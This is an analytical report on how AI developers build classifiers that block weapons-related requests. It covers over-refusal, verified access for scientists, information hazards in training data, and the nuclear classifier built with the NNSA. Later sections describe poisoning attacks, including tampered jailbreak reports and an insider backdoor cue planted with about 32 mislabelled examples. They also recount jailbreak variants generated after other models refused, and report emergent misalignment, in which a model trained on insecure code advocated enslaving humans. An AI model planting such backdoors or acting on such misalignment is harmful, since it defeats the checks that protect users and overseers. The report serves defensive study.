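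Anthropic hasn't published a miss rate for either version. It says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Readers can't infer the miss rate from the fallback figure, because harmful requests are so rare. In the opening example, fallbacks would fall by almost the same amount whether the new classifier caught all ten harmful queries or none.

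### Better examples and larger classifiers

Contrast examples, the harmless near-neighbours described earlier, are the natural remedy when a classifier blocks legitimate science because it contains alarming words. The August revision is the best evidence that they help in a real product, though it also changed the rule.

If a developer adds only harmless questions about malaria to the training data, the classifier may learn to treat any question about malaria as safe. The data therefore also needs harmful examples in plain vocabulary, like the red-team tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

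A developer can also use a larger, more accurate classifier to block fewer legitimate requests rather than catch more misuse, and use a cascade to limit the compute needed.

The GPT-5.5 results give a rough idea of how much a more careful second check might reduce refusals. The filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of those that got through. If the model had declined the blocked tasks at the same rate, total refusals would have fallen from 44% to about 7%. But when Wintermute and colleagues asked the model to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, the model rejected about a third of the tasks that reached it. The blocked tasks probably also looked more dangerous than the rest, so the model might have rejected more than a third of them.

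Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a classifier's judgement better. In LatchBio's test, GPT-OSS Safeguard wrote a median of 343 words when it correctly flagged a hazard and 141 when it missed one. On legitimate tasks, it wrote a median of 321 words when it wrongly flagged the task and 202 when it correctly allowed it. The extra reasoning helped it find hidden hazards but also led it to flag harmless work.

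### Fallback

Fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive, at least for a student with a homework question, but doesn't change how many there are. It helps much less when a researcher chose Fable 5 because the weaker model wasn't good enough, and it may not help with a long task that stops halfway. The company also loses business because of the interruptions. The founder of a firm that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason.

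Fallback can also lead developers to block more harmless requests, because each wrongful block does less damage. In the earlier calculation, the developer blocked any request with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. If fallback makes a wrongful block a tenth as bad, that threshold drops to about one in 100,000. This may be part of why Anthropic was willing to launch Fable 5 with such a broad classifier.

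The method also needs a second model that is good enough to be useful but weak enough to be safe. Anthropic currently has one in Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology and chemistry questions to Opus 5 trigger no fallback, because the company considers that model less dangerous in those fields. Finding a model that meets both conditions will become harder as the cheaper models improve.

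### Verified access for scientists

Verifying a scientist's identity and employer gives the developer information that isn't in the request. In the opening example, a flagged query has about a one-in-530 chance of being harmful, so a developer with a limit of one in 10,000 should block it. Suppose harmful queries are 100 times rarer among verified scientists. The same query from one of them, flagged by the same classifier, has about a one-in-53,000 chance of being harmful, so the developer should answer it.

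Verifying users is the only remedy here that can distinguish a vaccine maker from an attacker. Professional users, whom the August revision helped least, need it most. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published later in August, announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers, but researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models. The company was setting up a programme with the US government to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled its first participants. It now also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic describes as offering Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

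The benefit of verifying users depends on how much rarer misuse is among them, and the factor of 100 above is invented. Checking a user's employer should stop an impulsive amateur, but it may do little against a state weapons programme, which can place people in respectable institutions. State programmes are among the threats Anthropic cites. Someone who stole a verified account would also get its owner's permissions. Verified users therefore still need a classifier, but one that blocks a narrower range of requests, and probably some review of how they use the model over time.

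Verification also makes over-refusal depend partly on who is asking, rather than only on the topic. A scientist at a large university can prove who they are fairly easily, while a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may find it difficult or impossible. Anthropic hasn't published how many people have applied, how many it has turned away, or how often the looser safeguards still block the scientists it admits.

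## What dangers come from holding and training on hazardous examples?

A classifier learns to recognise dangerous answers from examples of them, so a developer that wants to stop weapons knowledge from spreading has to write some of it down, store it and let people check it. Such knowledge is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. The hazard is most obvious in the dataset, but it is also present in the model that wrote the data, in the people who read it, and perhaps in the finished classifier.

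### The dataset, its author and its readers

The question "how do I make substance X?" reveals almost nothing, because anyone able to misuse the answer could have thought of the question. A disguised version reveals a little more, since the disguise may still work on another company's model. Most of the danger is in correct answers. An output classifier has to train on answers, so its data are more hazardous than an input classifier's.

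A thief would also get more from the collection than from the same texts scattered across the web, where a novice can't tell which are useful and which are wrong. A labelled dataset does part of that sorting. Its categories show which activities experts consider dangerous, its labels separate dangerous passages from harmless chemistry on the same subject, and its grading rubrics list what a full answer should contain. A model wrote most of the answers, though, so some will be wrong. Fewer will be wrong as models improve, so if a developer regenerates the dataset in the same way each year, it becomes more dangerous.

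The helpful-only model that wrote the answers is more useful to a thief than the dataset, because it can also answer new questions. AI laboratories already keep such models for testing, so training a classifier doesn't create this hazard, but it does give more staff and more systems a reason to use the model. Developers without one have to find a substitute. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini, whose safety filters customers can adjust, to write variations on known jailbreaks after GPT and Claude models refused.

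A developer could make the generator less dangerous by removing hazardous documents from its original training data. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, lists this as a safeguard in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), but warns that dangerous abilities can also emerge from combinations of harmless data. A generator that knows less about weapons would also write less realistic harmful examples for the classifier to learn from.

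The people who test the system are also a risk. A participant who succeeds has both a forbidden answer and a method for getting more, and can still remember the answer after the company deletes its own copy. Anthropic chose the participants in its first bounty partly for their "demonstrated ethical judgment", and told them how the system was built.

### Can a score give away the training text?

A classifier that returns only a number can't output a recipe, but its scores may still depend on which examples it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a piece of text uses the scores to work out whether that text was in the training data.

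Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate data, so that one could serve as a reference when they attacked the other. For a text *x* with the correct label *y*, the attack computes

*s* = ln *f*(*y* | *x*) − ln *r*(*y* | *x*),

where *f* and *r* are the probabilities that the target and the reference give to the correct label. If the text is easy, both are confident. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 give *s* = 0.01, which is no evidence either way. If the text is borderline, the target might give 0.90 and the reference 0.45, so *s* = 0.69. The target is surprisingly sure of itself, and a likely reason is that it has seen the text before. The researchers therefore used a further classifier to pick out the hardest candidates and attacked only those.

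They tried this on a classifier that detects users in emotional distress. Among borderline conversations, the attack identified 19% of those in the training data at a false-positive rate of 5%. The standard attack found less than a third as many, hardly better than chance. About 79% of the attacker's identifications would be right if half of the candidate conversations were in the training data, but fewer than 4% would be if only one in a hundred was.

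This risk is small for weapons data because the attacker must already have the text. The attacker also needs the classifier's probabilities, and a chatbot's user normally sees only whether the system stopped the answer. Still, borderline examples leak the most, and developers particularly want those. Hughes and colleagues looked for a feature of the text that developers could use to filter out the vulnerable examples, and found none.

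Recovering text that the attacker doesn't have is much harder. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022) planted an artificial string in a classifier's training data 100 times, then tried to recover its last token from the preceding ones. The attack succeeded in half the attempts under the best settings, compared with about 1% or less for random guessing, so classifiers memorise some text. But a recipe is hundreds of tokens long, and even at 50% per token, the chance of getting 20 in a row is about one in a million if the attempts are independent. A developer is also unlikely to repeat one passage 100 times by accident.

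### Classifiers with public weights

The risk is greater when the classifier is a language model whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, because users can then make it generate text instead of classifying it.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that an open model can leak training data. They prompted OLMo 2, a chatbot model whose training data are public, with only the formatting that opens a user's turn. That formatting appeared only in the later stages of training, so the model tended to produce text from those stages. The researchers generated a million samples and compared them with the real training examples, and many were close copies. One sample reproduced a multiple-choice mathematics question with the same wording and correct answer but different wrong options.

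The researchers compared the texts by meaning because they estimate that a character-by-character comparison would have undercounted these copies at least tenfold. A developer who checks a guard model for leaks by searching its output for exact training passages could therefore miss many of them. But comparing meanings could also overstate the danger, because a copy of a weapons recipe with the wrong quantities may be useless.

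A smaller OLMo model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, although it was clearly worse at following instructions. Such copying also affects distillation, since a student model trained on a teacher's outputs may indirectly learn from the teacher's training data.

Barbero and colleagues tested chat and reasoning models rather than guard models, and how far the result applies to guards probably depends on what the guard was trained to predict. A guard trained only to predict the word "harmful" or "not" isn't directly trained to generate the exchange it classifies. Anthropic's output classifier is, because its loss includes a next-token term, which therefore also rewards memorising hazardous answers. This matters mainly if someone steals the weights. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can't generate text.

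*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found that memorisation rises with repetition, and that examples near the end of training can be memorised more strongly than ones repeated far more often earlier. A developer who plans to publish a guard could therefore remove duplicates and train on the most hazardous material early. Training the guard only on questions and harmless stand-ins would be safer still, but would make it worse at judging answers.

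### Users' conversations

Real conversations are valuable training data because synthetic ones are often too easy, as the Beam probe's results suggested, but using them puts users' privacy at risk. A flagged exchange might be a patient's question about symptoms or a biologist's unpublished idea. If a membership attack succeeds, the attacker learns that the exchange was in the training data and how the company labelled it.

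How developers prepare the data can increase or reduce this risk. They often have too few harmful examples and repeat them to balance the dataset. Hughes and colleagues measured the attack's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside. On borderline examples, the AUC rose by 0.11 when they used two exact copies of each example and by 0.14 when they used four. When they used paraphrases instead, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.10, and the classifier was also more accurate than one trained without the extra examples. In this experiment, paraphrasing therefore protected users and made the classifier more robust.

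The developer can also add random noise to the scores. Small amounts reduced the attack's AUC by two to five percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. One point is a lot for a weapons classifier that may flag only 0.1% of harmless traffic, so hiding the scores from users is a better first step.

Using contractors' conversations, as Anthropic did for its 2025 classifiers, avoids the privacy problem in training, but the company still has to look at real users' conversations once the system is running. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy notes that it is difficult to detect suspicious patterns in a user's behaviour over time without violating privacy or flagging harmless research.

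### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to use questions whose answers aren't dangerous. The ten forbidden questions in Anthropic's bounty were of this kind, so the company could show them to hundreds of strangers. The drawback is that such questions are less realistic, and a classifier that blocks answers to them may be worse at blocking dangerous answers. Anthropic recommends testing with questions that a malicious user would need answered.

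The developers of WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark from 2024, made a similar compromise. Its questions test knowledge close to the dangerous material instead of the material itself, and experts removed sensitive content before its release. The developers also checked it against US export controls, which can cover technical information as well as goods. These controls may affect who can work on a dataset, because showing controlled information to a foreign colleague can count as an export.

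For material that remains hazardous, the usual answer is to give different people different amounts of it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out three levels:

- The public gets the research question, the general methods, the main findings and harmless sample tasks.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get detailed methods and fully specified threat models.
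- Training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses stay with the developer and others directly responsible for safety, such as the relevant government agencies.

Details of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The guidance is about tests of a model's biological abilities, but a classifier's training data raise the same problem. The guidance also warns of attention hazards, where a publication does harm by pointing out where the danger is, as a detailed constitution could. Anthropic's published constitution for chemical weapons reveals little because it relies on a public treaty list, but an equally precise one for biology might show readers which dangerous topics to look up.

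*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on laboratory data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from level 0, which covers the vast majority of the data and would have no restrictions, to level 4, which would cover data on variants more dangerous than known viruses. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, and that nobody can take such data back once it is on the open web.

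These levels don't cover red-team prompts, but several of the controls would suit them. Audit logs record who opened which file. Decoy records raise an alarm when someone opens them. In a trusted research environment, approved users send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid users to take away the weights of any model they train. A refusal classifier would need an exception to that rule, because it has to leave the environment to be useful. The exception would be easiest to justify for a probe and hardest for a generative guard.

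Strict controls slow legitimate work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the Biosecurity Data Levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A classifier team faces a smaller version of this problem when a new jailbreak appears and the person who could fix the classifier isn't allowed to see the data.

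Synthetic data is easier to replace after deletion than most other kinds of data, because the developer can generate a new set from the constitution. But if the classifier later shows a blind spot, nobody can search the deleted data for the cause.

Secrecy also makes the research harder to check. Anthropic has withheld details or figures for several of the choices described earlier, so other developers have to repeat the work and outsiders have to take the conclusions on trust. Withholding the hazardous answers themselves is easy to defend, but there is less reason to withhold numbers that would help other companies build better classifiers and be of little use to an attacker.

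### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear weapons it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal. The two couldn't share the agency's classified information or Anthropic's user conversations with each other.

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list, in a form they could legally share, of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes,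 and they repeated the cycle. The experts could therefore correct the classifier's mistakes without revealing the secrets behind their corrections.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so if there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 3.7% would still flag none of 80 harmless prompts about one time in twenty. The result is encouraging, but so few harmless prompts can't show that the false-positive rate is anywhere near the 0.1% or less that a busy chatbot needs.

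The test may also have been too easy. Anthropic refined the classifier between rounds of testing, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used the synthetic prompts for training as well as testing, though Anthropic's account mentions only testing. On real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

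Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, dismisses the project as a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier protects classified designs, but a weaker one if a model can help an attacker by collecting and explaining public information, which is the main worry in biology. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the NNSA's red-teaming results, which would show how much Claude knows, aren't public.

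The same arrangement could work for biology, with a government laboratory or an institute checking labels that a company generates. It would have the same main weakness. If the experts leave an indicator off the list because it is too sensitive to share, the classifier may miss the conversations that matter most.

### Poisoned examples

The dataset can be tampered with as well as leaked, because anyone who can add examples to it can influence what the classifier learns.

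One way to corrupt a classifier's training data is through reports of new jailbreaks. The rapid-response method described earlier trains a classifier on a model's imitations of each reported attack. Huang and colleagues, who say that Anthropic's production safeguards use this method, showed that tampered reports can corrupt the imitations. With about 1% of the training data affected, the classifier flagged up to 100% of harmless requests of a chosen type, or missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a chosen cue. When they targeted high-school biology, the classifier wrongly flagged 47% of the questions. Such false flags could keep scientists from using a product, even though they wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

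The defences Huang and colleagues tried worked fairly well against these attacks. A model that screened incoming reports missed about 10% of the tampered ones and wrongly rejected about 4% of the genuine ones. When a model trained to resist hidden instructions wrote the imitations, the share of questions wrongly flagged in one targeted subject fell from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably do better. Before publishing, they notified the companies most likely to be affected.

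An employee with access to the training data could tamper with it directly. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, tested whether an insider could plant a backdoor that makes the classifier pass anything containing a secret cue. In a classifier for biological harms, about 32 mislabelled examples were enough, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. In a version of Anthropic's internal classifier, 32 mislabelled examples made the cue work on 67 of 100 test prompts, and 128 made it work on all of them. The classifier's results on ordinary jailbreak tests hardly changed, so red-teamers would probably not have noticed the backdoor.

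*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) had found the same pattern in chat models, where success depended on the number of bad examples, not their share. A developer therefore can't make the data safe by adding more good examples. Spot checks don't help much either. Someone who reads 500 random examples out of 33,000 has about a 38% chance of seeing any of the 32 bad ones, and under a 2% chance if the dataset has a million examples. A program that checks every label against a second model's judgement would be more likely to find them.

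Bowers and colleagues suggest restricting access to the training data, which would also make theft harder. But fewer people could then notice wrong labels. Logging every change and requiring a second person to approve it would keep some of that scrutiny.

### Does harmful text change the model that learns it?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a side effect of narrow training that they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant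 would write such answers, as well as how to write flawed code.

Training a chat model to answer weapons questions might cause a similar change. The helpful-only generator is the model most at risk, and if it became subtly hostile, it could produce bad training data as well as dangerous answers. A classifier is instead trained to label harmful answers as harmful, which is closer to the security class than to the careless assistant. Anthropic's output classifier is a partial exception because it is also trained to predict the harmful text. But it returns only a score, so any change in its character could affect users only through wrong scores. Training a linear probe does not change the main model's weights.
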